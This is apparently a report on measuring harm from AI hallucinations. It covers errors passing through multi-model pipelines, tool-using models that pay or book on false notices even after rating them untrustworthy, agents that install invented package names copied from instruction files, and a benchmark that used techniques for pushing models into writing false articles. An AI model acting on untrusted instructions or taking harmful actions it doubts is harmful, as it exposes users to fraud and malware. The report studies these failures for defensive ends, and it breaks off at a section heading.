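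In the experiment, a program altered 346 figures right after the researcher's step, in answers to 140 questions about real filings. It changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims at every step, without access to the filings. It flagged 72% of the errors in the researcher's notes but only 51% in the final reports. A simple program that compared the numbers with the correct ones caught 92% in the notes and 67% in the final reports. In the final reports, 24% of the errors escaped both checks.

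Part of that fall is harmless, because later steps leave a lot out and no checker can flag a figure that is no longer in the text. When Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on another model without any checks, 39% of the false figures were missing from the final report.

They describe an error as passing through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and, once the reviewer has approved it, "invisible". To estimate how easily errors move from one state to the next, they put a check at each of the three handovers and counted the errors each check missed.

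| Handover | What the error becomes | Missed, as a share of all 346 errors | Missed, as a share of errors still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | A derived figure | 24.6% | about 22% |
| Analyst to writer | Part of a narrative | 48.3% | about 26% |
| Writer to reviewer | An approved conclusion | 89.3% | about 56% |

Singh and Pawar treat the 89.3% as the chance that an error escapes detection once it is part of a narrative. But this figure seems to count errors as missed even if they were no longer in the text. Only about a quarter of the errors remained by the last handover, and the check flagged a little under half of those. The last column, calculated from the study's other results, adjusts for this. Errors do get harder to catch as they turn into prose, but the last check probably misses a little over half of those still in the text rather than nine in ten.

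In the study's model, an error's chance of escaping depends only on its current state, so the chance of surviving the whole pipeline is

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

or about 11%. The measured rate was 16.2%. Multiplying works only if each check offers a fresh chance to catch the error, and these checks mostly caught the same errors again. The first one missed 85, and the other two found only about five of those. A developer who repeats one kind of check at every step therefore gains less than the formula suggests.

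### Where to put the check

Without checks, 60.7% of the false figures survived into the final report. A single check at the end lowered this only to 58.4%. With a check at every handover, 16.2% survived. In that setup, 96 of the 140 reports contained none of the planted errors, compared with 28 when the only check came at the end. The first of these three checks, made before the analyst started calculating, caught nearly everything that all three caught together. Singh and Pawar advise developers to add that check first.

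The comparison is less fair to the late check than it looks, because that check could flag an error but could not change the report. It therefore could not have lowered survival, and the difference of 2.3 points is probably chance. The same check would be much more useful to a company that held back or restarted every flagged report. In the earlier test, comparing numbers still exposed two-thirds of the errors in the finished text. Early checks do have advantages, because the figure still looks like the one in the filing and no later work depends on it yet.

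The checks also had the correct figures to compare against. A company's own pipeline would usually have the filing, but not a list of the correct figures taken from it. Without the correct figures, models found it harder to spot errors, even in the researcher's notes. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 87% of the errors, and Llama 3 70B caught 51%. The models did better on percentages, where a large error often looks absurd, than on dollar amounts, where it can look normal.

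A correct warning did not always lead to a corrected report. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the false figure was removed but the next step did not put in the right one. The resulting gaps lowered the reports' average consistency score to 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.4 with the late check. The score does not measure truth, so a consistent report about a false figure still scores well.

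The best place for a check in the letting firm's pipeline would be between the summary and the form, while a program or person can still compare the sentence about the eviction with the court's docket.

### Do later models correct earlier ones?

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors tend to shrink when AI models build on one another's answers. They had chains of two or three models write about ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, with each model building on the earlier answers. In the three-model chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.42 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. From one model to the next, the later model corrected an error in 35% of the claims the researchers tracked and softened one in 19%. Another 21% stayed wrong, 7% got worse, and 11% disappeared.

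A vague sentence is less likely to be false but also tells the reader less, so softening a claim does not always improve it. The researchers scored factual accuracy separately, and it fell from 0.79 to 0.77 along the chain. A single model that could consult documents scored 0.82.

The order of the models also explains some of the improvement. Each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama may write text that gets lower hallucination scores in any position. In further runs with the order changed, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 in last place, compared with 0.42 in first. Writing later in the chain seems to lower a model's score, but by less than the main result suggests.

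Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied debate instead of a chain. Three copies of a model answered the same question, read each other's reasoning and voted. Some copies had first read a false passage about the question. A copy working alone lost 12 to 43 percentage points of accuracy after reading such a passage, while irrelevant passages mostly did little damage.

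When one of the three copies had read the passage, debate was no better than a majority vote among copies that did not communicate, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. The two unaffected copies could have outvoted the third, but discussion gave the third a chance to win them over. The third copy did this mainly by disagreeing more often, not by being unusually persuasive, and speaking last also helped it. When most or all of the copies had read the passage, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points in some tests. Even so, three misinformed copies did much worse than one copy that had never seen the passage.

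Becker and colleagues also tried two simple remedies. Adding a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points, with no significant loss when the information was true. A verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, and on moral questions it lowered accuracy for two of the three models.

| | Financial pipeline | Chain of revisions | Debate |
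|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B |
| Task | Reports on company filings | Answers on ten general topics | Commonsense, moral and factual questions |
| Source of the errors | Figures altered by a program | Mostly the models' own hallucinations | False passages written by a model |
| What later models could see | Only the previous step's text | The original request and all earlier answers | The question and the other copies' reasoning |
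| Result without an outside check | 61% of false figures survived | Hallucination score fell by about a third | Better than a simple vote only when most copies were misinformed |

All three studies found that later models remove some errors and leave many others. How many they remove probably depends on the information available to them. A model revising an answer about photosynthesis can draw on its training text, but the writer in the financial pipeline had no way to discover Boeing's true costs. The invented eviction would also be hard to correct, even for a stronger model, because general knowledge doesn't reveal how a particular court case ended. The model would need access to the docket.

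The financial pipeline's late check and the verifier in the debates both ran when little could still change, because the report was finished or the copies had already stated their answers. Neither test shows that a late check must fail if it can stop the process.

### When the last program can pay, book or send

The last program in a pipeline may be a model with tools, which can issue instructions that other software carries out, such as an order to pay a bill. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, gave five models simulated tools for making payments, filling in web forms, sending messages and changing calendars. They then presented 196 false notices. Some asked for money or passwords, and others announced changes to a schedule, place or procedure. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and then the user asked it to do what the notice required.

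The models often acted on notices they had just rated 3 or lower. Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 27% of these cases, three other models in 63% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B in 99%. A low rating therefore gives little protection unless the surrounding software blocks the action. Asking for the rating did reduce harmful actions, by an average of 15 percentage points.

Gemini refused every false request for money or passwords, but it acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, places and procedures, even though it had rated them 1.7 on average. These notices most resemble ordinary hallucinations, which are more likely to contain a wrong date than a demand for a password.

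The experiment may overstate how reckless the models would be in use. The user had directly asked for the action, and people who ask an assistant to pay a bill have usually decided to pay it. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell by nearly half, but so did legitimate ones. Four of the five models were also fairly small. The researchers had two other models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, write deliberately false notices, so the experiment tested deception rather than hallucination. The results are still relevant to pipelines, because a model that receives a wrong date usually can't tell whether a person lied or another program made it up.

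A warning about false information significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but it could also reduce legitimate ones. It cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7% of the false notices, and its legitimate actions from 89% to 48% of the genuine ones. If 10 in every 1,000 notices were false, the warning would prevent about two harmful actions and block about 400 legitimate ones. That might be acceptable for large payments, where a person could approve the blocked ones, but hardly for calendar entries.

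Extra training gave stronger protection in the two models that received it. In a test with real scam messages and false claims from fact-checking archives, it reduced Gemma 2 9B's rate of harmful actions from 87% to 16%, but also reduced its rate of legitimate actions from 98% to 84%. Without the rating step, the trained model still took the harmful action 44% of the time.

### Software packages that do not exist

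Programmers often use packages of ready-made code, which an installer downloads by name from a public registry. A model that writes code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. The installer normally reports an error and stops. But anyone can register an unused name for free and fill the package with malicious code, which the installer will then download. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The model's error is unintended, and it causes this harm only if an attacker exploits it.

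In a study of models from 2023 and 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and open-source models 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and found that they invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named. Churilov's count excludes some false alarms, such as code that correctly uses a package's internal name, so the commercial models may have improved by less than the difference between the two studies' figures. The one open-weight model among the five did about as well as the others.

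Some small models still do far worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model small enough to run on an ordinary computer invented 39% of the packages it named.

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. Attackers seem to have done this rarely so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to protect the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

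An invented name can also spread through instructions that people copy without checking. In October 2025 someone published 47 model-written instruction files for AI agents, which are models that can run commands on a computer. At least two of the files told agents to use a package called react-codeshift. No such package existed, and the name seems to blend two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod. People copied the files, and one version was in Japanese. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that by January 2026 the name appeared in 237 code collections on the website GitHub.

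Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name with an empty package before an attacker could. Automatic scanners download almost any new package on its first day, but this one still had one to four downloads a day after that. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, though download counts don't show who or what made the request. Nobody was harmed. Aikido sells protection against attacks of this kind, so it has an interest in publicising them.

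A program can easily check whether a package exists by looking it up in the registry. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built such a check for code from models that run on a user's own computer. These models invented package names in up to 10% of routine tasks and in 40% to 73% of tasks designed to make them do so. The check fails once an attacker registers an invented name, because the package then exists. Raj and Sahu therefore added a second check for suspicious features in the name and in the registry's information about the package.

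### Decisions about people

An invented package name stays in the code, where someone can find it later, but a job applicant rejected by software may have only the rejection to examine.

The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* says that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the hiring claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). If the plaintiff is right, software already rejects applicants before a person considers them. But he alleges discrimination, not that the software invented something about him. Well-documented hiring decisions based on invented text are much harder to find.

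This is weak evidence that they are rare, because almost nobody can notice one. The applicant sees only a rejection, and the employer sees only a score. The sentence that produced the score may exist only briefly, while one program passes it to another. If nobody saved it, running the pipeline again may produce a different sentence. Employers also have little reason to investigate people they did not hire.

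Invented details can be harder to detect than discrimination because the people they affect may have nothing in common. If software rejects older applicants far more often than younger ones with similar qualifications, a lawyer with enough records can show it. But suppose a program screens 100,000 applicants for 10,000 interviews and invents a disqualifying detail about one in 500. Up to 200 people would lose an interview they deserved, and their rejections would look like the other 90,000 or so. A false summary that led to a refused insurance claim, a stopped benefit or a closed account would be just as hard to trace.

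People notice an automated mistake more easily when it produces something strange, like the invitation to diabetic eye screening that reached a man without diabetes. A mistaken rejection is harder to notice because it doesn't seem strange, particularly to someone who has already had several rejections.

Another lawsuit could give applicants more to examine. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether companies that use AI to score job applicants must follow American rules on consumer reports. Those rules let people see what a reporting company holds about them and dispute mistakes. If the rules apply, an applicant could challenge an invented eviction or criminal record, provided the company had kept the text. If it had kept only the score, the applicant would learn that it was 540 but not why.

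## How can the harm be measured?

An error rate counts false answers regardless of their consequences. Oumi's test of AI Overviews counted the wrong opening year for Bob Marley's museum as one error. An Overview that falsely called a fiddler a sex offender would also have counted as one error. A false report of an eviction that only another program read would not have counted at all.

Multiplying the stages between a false answer and the harm it does gives the expected harm:

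expected harm = N × e × (1 − c × d) × a × L

The expected harm is N × e × (1 − cd) × a × L, where N is the number of answers that people read and e is the error rate. A reader checks a false answer with probability c, and the check finds the error with probability d, so 1 − cd is the share of errors that get through. People act harmfully on a fraction a of these errors, with an average loss of L.

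In an invented example, people read a million answers, of which 9%, or 90,000, are false. They check 10% of the false answers and find the error in half of those, so they catch 4,500 errors and miss 85,500. They act harmfully on 1% of the errors they miss, which makes 855 harmful acts. At an average loss of £100 per act, the harm totals £85,500.

If readers check twice as often, the number of harmful acts falls only to 810. If the developer halves the error rate, it falls to about 428. To get the same reduction from checking alone, readers would have to catch more than half of all false answers instead of one in twenty. The comparison depends on the starting values, though. If readers already checked 40% of false answers and those checks found 90% of the errors, there would be 576 harmful acts, and doubling the checks would cut that to 252.

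### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula multiplies averages, which is reliable only if the quantities are unrelated. They are probably related, because readers have less reason to check a plausible error and more reason to act on it.

Suppose half of the 90,000 errors look odd and half look plausible. Readers check 18% of the odd ones and find the error 90% of the time, but check only 2% of the plausible ones and find the error 10% of the time. They act on 0.2% of the undetected odd errors and 1.8% of the undetected plausible ones. The simple averages are still 10%, 50% and 1%, and the total hardly changes, at 884 harmful acts. But doubling the checks now prevents only 16 of them, compared with 45 before, because most of the extra checks are of odd errors, which few readers would have acted on.

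Losses are also very uneven, so a study that finds only trivial losses is weak evidence that the total is small. If 854 of the 855 harmful acts cost £10 each and one costs £1 million, the average loss is about £1,180. A researcher who examined 100 of the acts at random would have an 88% chance of missing the £1 million loss, and would then estimate the total at £8,550 instead of about £1 million.

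### Errors that people copy

So far each false answer counts once, but people and programs also copy false statements. If each appearance of an error leads to r further copies on average, the total number of appearances per original error is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

provided that r is below 1. With r at 0.2, the 855 harmful acts become about 1,069, if a copy does as much damage as the original. With r at 0.5 the total doubles, and at 0.9 it is ten times as large. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the error keeps spreading until people correct it or there is nobody left to copy it.

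It would be hard to measure r accurately enough to use this. When r is near 1, a small error in measuring it changes the total a lot. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, doubles the total. r is also an average, and it may come from a few errors that spread widely. If one error in a hundred gets 50 copies and the rest get none, r is 0.5, but a researcher who followed 50 errors would have about a 60% chance of seeing no copying at all.

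Copies of a false statement can also do more damage than the original. The invented West Ham match, for example, was easier to doubt in a Copilot window than in a police report. However, many later mentions of a famous error are corrections, which repeat the false statement but do little harm.

### What each method can measure

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of answers | The error rate for a chosen set of questions | Whether anyone read or used the answers |
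| Population baselines | How many errors reached finished documents, including errors that nobody noticed | Which errors they were, and what they did to readers |
| Experiments with planted errors | How often people follow a false answer | How people behave with other sources and more at stake |
| Browsing logs | How often readers open a source | Checks that need no click, and what readers believed afterwards |
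| Incident databases | That a kind of harm has happened, and roughly how | Harm that nobody noticed, linked to AI or reported |
| Evidence of lost business | The loss in a particular case | Customers who left without giving a reason |

Population baselines, such as Zhao and colleagues' comparison of references before and after 2023, are especially useful because they include errors that nobody caught. The method needs a long record from before people used AI, which exists for research papers but not for chatbot conversations.

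Evidence of lost business gives the most direct estimate of L, but it covers few of the people affected. Wolf River can connect only a tiny part of its claimed losses to particular contracts. *Musician Cancelled as AI Falsely Accuses Him of Horrific Crimes* points out that there is "no telling" how many other organisers decided against hiring MacIsaac.

Filling in the formula with an error rate from an audit, a rate of checking from browsing logs and a rate of acting from an experiment would not describe any real group of readers, because the figures come from different settings. Oumi asked obscure trivia questions, Pew's panel members searched for whatever they liked, and the people in the puzzle experiments had no links to open. A search company could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of the answers it shows, marking each one true or false, recording whether the reader looked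 elsewhere, and asking some of those readers a few weeks later what they had done with the answer.

### Scoring how hard a text is to check

Of the quantities in the formula, d, the chance that a check finds the error, may be the hardest to get from any of these methods. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, study a related question, which is how demanding a false article looks to a fact-checker who has to decide what to investigate first. They made 5,880 requests for false or misleading articles to seven models, using seven techniques for getting models to comply. GPT-5.2 then rated each resulting article from 1 to 5 on five scales:

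- how many specific claims it makes that someone could prove false
- how much harm it would do if people believed it
- how authoritative its sources sound
- how closely it resembles real journalism
- how much work it would take to check.

The overall score is the average rating multiplied by the share of requests that produced a usable article and by the share that the model did not refuse.

Two people rated 100 of the articles, and GPT-5.2's ratings agreed with theirs at least as well as researchers conventionally require for tentative conclusions. A separate AI agent with web search then fact-checked the articles. It tended to find too little evidence to settle a claim more often in the groups that GPT-5.2 had rated as more work to check.

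The score has two problems as a measure of harm from hallucination. First, the human raters could not look anything up, so they judged how hard an article seemed to check, not how often a real check would succeed. Second, the overall score depends heavily on refusals. Invented articles from one technique averaged 76% of the maximum rating and those from another averaged 70%, but the overall scores were 28 and 69 because models refused far more of the first technique's requests. The refusal rate matters to someone who studies deliberate disinformation, but a model's refusal to write other articles does not help a reader who already has a false one.

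The articles most like ordinary hallucinations came from a task in which models distorted a real news story. With one technique, 83% of the claims in the distorted stories were still supported. Those stories were rated highest for authority and lowest for the work needed to check them. The low rating for checking work makes sense for each claim, but it may be misleading for the whole text. The eviction summary is also mostly true, so checking most of its details would make it look reliable.

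Huang and colleagues also found that an article cost 1.45 US cents on average for a model to write and about 18 cents for the agent to check, or 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from just under 4 to 169 across models, mainly because some models write very cheaply. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article. The ratio is a serious problem for a platform with millions of posts to screen. A letting agent about to turn someone away could easily afford 22 cents, but the checking agent could search only public sources and would sometimes have failed to reach a verdict.

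### Who reports incidents, and what stays hidden

Incident databases depend on somebody noticing the harm. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

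Just 123 named contributors sent in 84% of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and most of these contributors had read a news article about an incident and submitted it. The AIID encourages people to submit an event even if they doubt that it qualifies, and human editors then decide.

The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and everything else, and write the summaries. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. Both databases depend mainly on what journalists choose to cover.

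Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions a harmful event must meet to get into a database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, and a record has to survive. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If each condition had a 50% chance (an invented figure) of being met, fewer than 2% of harmful events would get in.

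The rejected applicant's case would fail the second condition, because he would have no reason to suspect AI. MacIsaac's case met all six. He was well known, the accusation was shocking, the people who cancelled the concert explained why, and English-language newspapers covered the story.

Incident databases are even less likely to include slow harms. They usually define an incident as a single event, so harm that accumulates rarely qualifies, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). That definition would exclude most of the harms from careless speech that worry Wachter and colleagues.

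Companies can record much more about their own systems, but outsiders can't analyse records that stay inside the company, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. The AIID has tried to collect official responses from the companies involved but has received very few, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

### Double counting

A database can also count the same event more than once. In the OECD's monitor, an article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become a separate entry. This is a particular problem for false AI text because lawsuits and official inquiries often begin months after the harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three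 cases remained.

Combining databases adds more duplicates. The AI Incident Database has an entry for MacIsaac's cancelled concert, and the OECD's monitor has one for his lawsuit, *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation*. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analysed 9,705 entries from three databases without removing the duplicates between them. Leaving them in matters little for a study of how companies respond to incidents, but it would be a serious flaw in an estimate of total harm.

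A single database entry can cover many events. *Google AI Overviews*, an entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID), includes both a hunter in Idaho who received a citation for hunting a day early after relying on an AI-written search result and warnings from wildlife agencies in several states. Some grouping is unavoidable, because even a rare hallucination in a popular chatbot can affect thousands of people, as Paeth and colleagues note. The AIID therefore files a similar case as a "variant" of the first one reported.

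The OECD's monitor goes further and treats all the wrong answers in AI Overviews as one incident, *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily*. The AI model's stated reason for classifying it this way was that spreading false information itself harms the people who rely on it. On that view an error rate would measure harm, but the entry contains no evidence that anyone lost anything. Its AI-written summary also wrongly gives 9–15% as the share of search results with incorrect or unsupported answers. Oumi's figures of 9% and 15% covered only incorrect answers, and only searches that showed an Overview.

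### Doubtful attribution and *State v. Smith*

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence lawyer's brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain where they came from, but she told the court that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court struck out the citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It made no finding about how the fake cases got into the brief.

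Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a company called Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among 48 incidents in its tracker of AI failures. The entry described the lawyer's denial accurately but named generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's rules exclude judgments that identify a false citation without establishing where it came from.

The lawyer's denial does not rule out AI use. In March the same court considered another brief, with at least 20 fictitious or inaccurate citations, and concluded that that lawyer's explanations "lack credibility", according to *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer; Explanation For Errors ‘Lacks Credibility’* (Mealey's, 2026). Trackers that drop every case without a finding on AI use will miss some real hallucinations, but those that keep them all will include some human mistakes, so it would be better to list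 such cases separately.

Researchers could also apply Zhao and colleagues' baseline method to courts by counting the non-existent cases cited in briefs filed before ChatGPT's release. They could then estimate how many of today's fake cases are due to AI without determining where any particular one came from.

Even when AI was certainly used, its effect on a decision can be unclear. The AI Incident Database's *West Midlands Police* page describes the invented match as part of the material "used to justify" the ban on Maccabi's supporters, but the advice to ban them came before the report containing the match. The page lists four harmed parties, including the club, its supporters and "epistemic integrity". A count of harmed parties across the database would therefore include four from an error that may not have changed the decision.

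Incident databases provide little information about L. In a pilot study for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Financial losses are just as hard to determine. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to the American financial regulator. When a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost.

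### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

The number of entries in a database depends on three things:

entries = answers read × harm per answer × chance that a database records the harm

If use triples, harm per answer halves and journalists report twice the share of harms, the number of entries triples even though each answer is safer. Journalists can also lose interest as AI errors become ordinary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes both effects in the AIID and argues that growing underreporting probably outweighs the extra attention.

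In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate growth in use from growth in danger. Counting these harms raises the same problem as counting harms from hallucination. The researchers found more cases in the two databases in 2025 than in 2024. They then used OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use to estimate how many American conversations involved someone seeking support about suicide or self-harm. These rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while those with a harmful response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third.

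These estimates assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The researchers also calculated only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen. The approach is still much better than comparing raw counts. To use it for hallucinations, companies would have to publish similar figures on how many people see AI answers about health, law or named individuals, and how many of those answers are false.

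Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower bound on harm. That seems right for false AI text in general, because unreported cases must far outnumber recorded ones like *State v. Smith*.

### What would the reader have believed otherwise?

The harm an AI answer adds is the harm that happens with it minus the harm that would have happened without it. Even a perfect count of harmful acts would not measure this, because people also made mistakes before they had AI systems. Without the summary, the letting agent might have opened the docket, seen the word "eviction" in the case title and turned the applicant away anyway.

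In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, access to a chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 15 points when the chatbot was wrong. On those figures, access would lower average accuracy only if more than 62.5% of the chatbot's answers were wrong. If 9% were wrong, access would raise average accuracy by about 21 points.

That result is favourable to AI partly because the alternative was to solve a tricky puzzle alone. Most people who ask Google a question would otherwise have read the ordinary search results, and an AI answer may be only slightly better than those, or worse. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used their normal sources named a relevant condition more often than people who used a model. The same system can therefore look useful or harmful depending on what its users would have done instead.

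An average over questions also treats them all as equally important. Twenty correct answers about films do not make up for one wrong answer about a drug dose, even for the same reader.

### Why users' gains do not compensate a third party

Suppose a thousand letting agents each save £5 worth of time by using AI summaries, and one applicant loses £2,000 because a summary is false. The net gain is £3,000, so the summaries are a success if we simply add up everyone's gains and losses. Economists sometimes accept this kind of calculation because the winners could compensate the loser and still be better off. But the agents don't pay the applicant anything, and they probably don't know he exists.

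Users differ from the applicant because their own gains can offset their losses. Someone who asks a chatbot hundreds of questions a year may be misled by a few of the answers and still be better off. Users also chose to take the risk and can stop. The applicant did not choose it, and the time the agents save does not help him find a flat.

The risk of false accusations probably isn't spread evenly. A person who shares a name with a convicted criminal, or who has a dismissed court case on record, is more exposed than other people and gets no more benefit from AI in return. One could reply that the applicant probably uses AI too and so shares in its benefits elsewhere, but this has less force if the risk is uneven.

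Harm to third parties should also be compared with what would have happened without AI. Someone who searched for MacIsaac's name and saw only ordinary results might still have found an article about the other man and confused the two. To measure how much Overviews add to this risk, researchers could show some people the Overview and others only the links, then compare how many in each group believe a false accusation. They should report harm to third parties separately from the average benefit to users, because in a combined figure enough satisfied users can outweigh almost any loss to one person.

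## What makes readers check, and what protects those who do not?

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is easy to add but seems to achieve very little. In a review of 18 studies, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had weaker and more mixed effects than other measures. In one trial, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were about as likely to follow its diagnostic advice as students who did not. In another, a message that AI is unreliable lowered people's general trust in AI but did not protect them from the particular falsehoods they read.

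A warning that covers every sentence gives readers no reason to check one sentence over another. More specific cues worked better. People relied less on wrong answers that cited sources or visibly contradicted themselves. Explanations, however, made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. For example, the letting agent might read that the tool often gets the outcomes of court cases wrong. Blanchard and colleagues call this approach promising, though they cite only one study that tried it.

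The reviewers also criticize researchers for rarely measuring what happens between the cue and the decision. All 18 studies looked at reliance, but by the reviewers' count only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. If people reject more wrong answers after seeing a cue, they may have looked something up, or they may have become warier of everything and rejected more right answers too. In an experiment with 400 people, a permanent disclaimer and highlighting uncertain words both reduced excessive reliance in some settings, but neither generally made people better at telling good advice from bad.

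### Checking more, or checking the right answers

The ideal cue would make people check more when the answer is wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing a model's uncertainty has this effect. They gave 192 Americans, nearly all with degrees, eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four of which were wrong. Participants could open the answer's links or use a search panel, and the software logged what they did. One group saw no sign of the model's uncertainty. The other groups saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

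People who saw a score for each step searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no scores. The group with scores searched on 33.9% of the questions the model got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, while the group without scores searched at similar rates in both cases. The step scores therefore seem to have led people to search less on right answers but no more on wrong ones, which saves time without catching more errors.

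A single score for the whole answer also seemed to direct checking towards errors. People shown this score reported searching on 51.2% of the questions the model got wrong and 39.7% of those it got right. Shading individual words had no such effect, and it raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Accuracy was highest, at 65.7%, when people saw neither the score nor any other display. The model was often confident when it was wrong, and the questions were hard even for people who checked. One participant who reported careful web searches got half the answers right, the same as would be expected from guessing.

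People can also check a chatbot's claims and still side with it. In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but they agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong. Those who trusted the chatbot most tended to ask it more questions instead of opening outside sources.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested confidence labels and source icons on 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong version of the drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated wrong answers 3.63 on average and right answers 3.78. Labelling an answer high confidence instead of low raised its rating by about the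 same amount, 0.15 points, whether or not the answer was right. Such a label can help only if it is accurate, and even then only slightly. Participants saw only a screenshot, so the experiment did not measure whether a label would have led them to check.

Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that a confidence label could discourage checking. One user thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Some users took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate.

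Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) told all participants to check, so their experiment shows how well people check, not whether they choose to. They gave 162 people 15 AI answers about three science articles, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked against the full article and another against the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording. A third group got only an AI-written explanation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from each group's average accuracy and acceptance rate.

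| What people had to check with | Seconds per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | about 91% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | about 84% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | about 98% | about 40% |

People given the model's explanation were the fastest and missed more than half of the errors. They also accepted nearly every right answer, so their overall accuracy was still 80.8%, compared with 85.7% for people given the full article, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so an explanation that gave the case for and against might do less harm.

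The paragraphs are a good compromise for simple facts, though people who had them also rejected more right answers. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, the full text may be safer. It would probably help the letting agent most to see the docket's line about the dismissal next to the sentence about the eviction.

Of these experiments, Villavicencio and colleagues' most directly tested whether people checked more when the answer was wrong. People checked more selectively with two of its three displays, but accuracy did not improve.

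### Models that decline to answer

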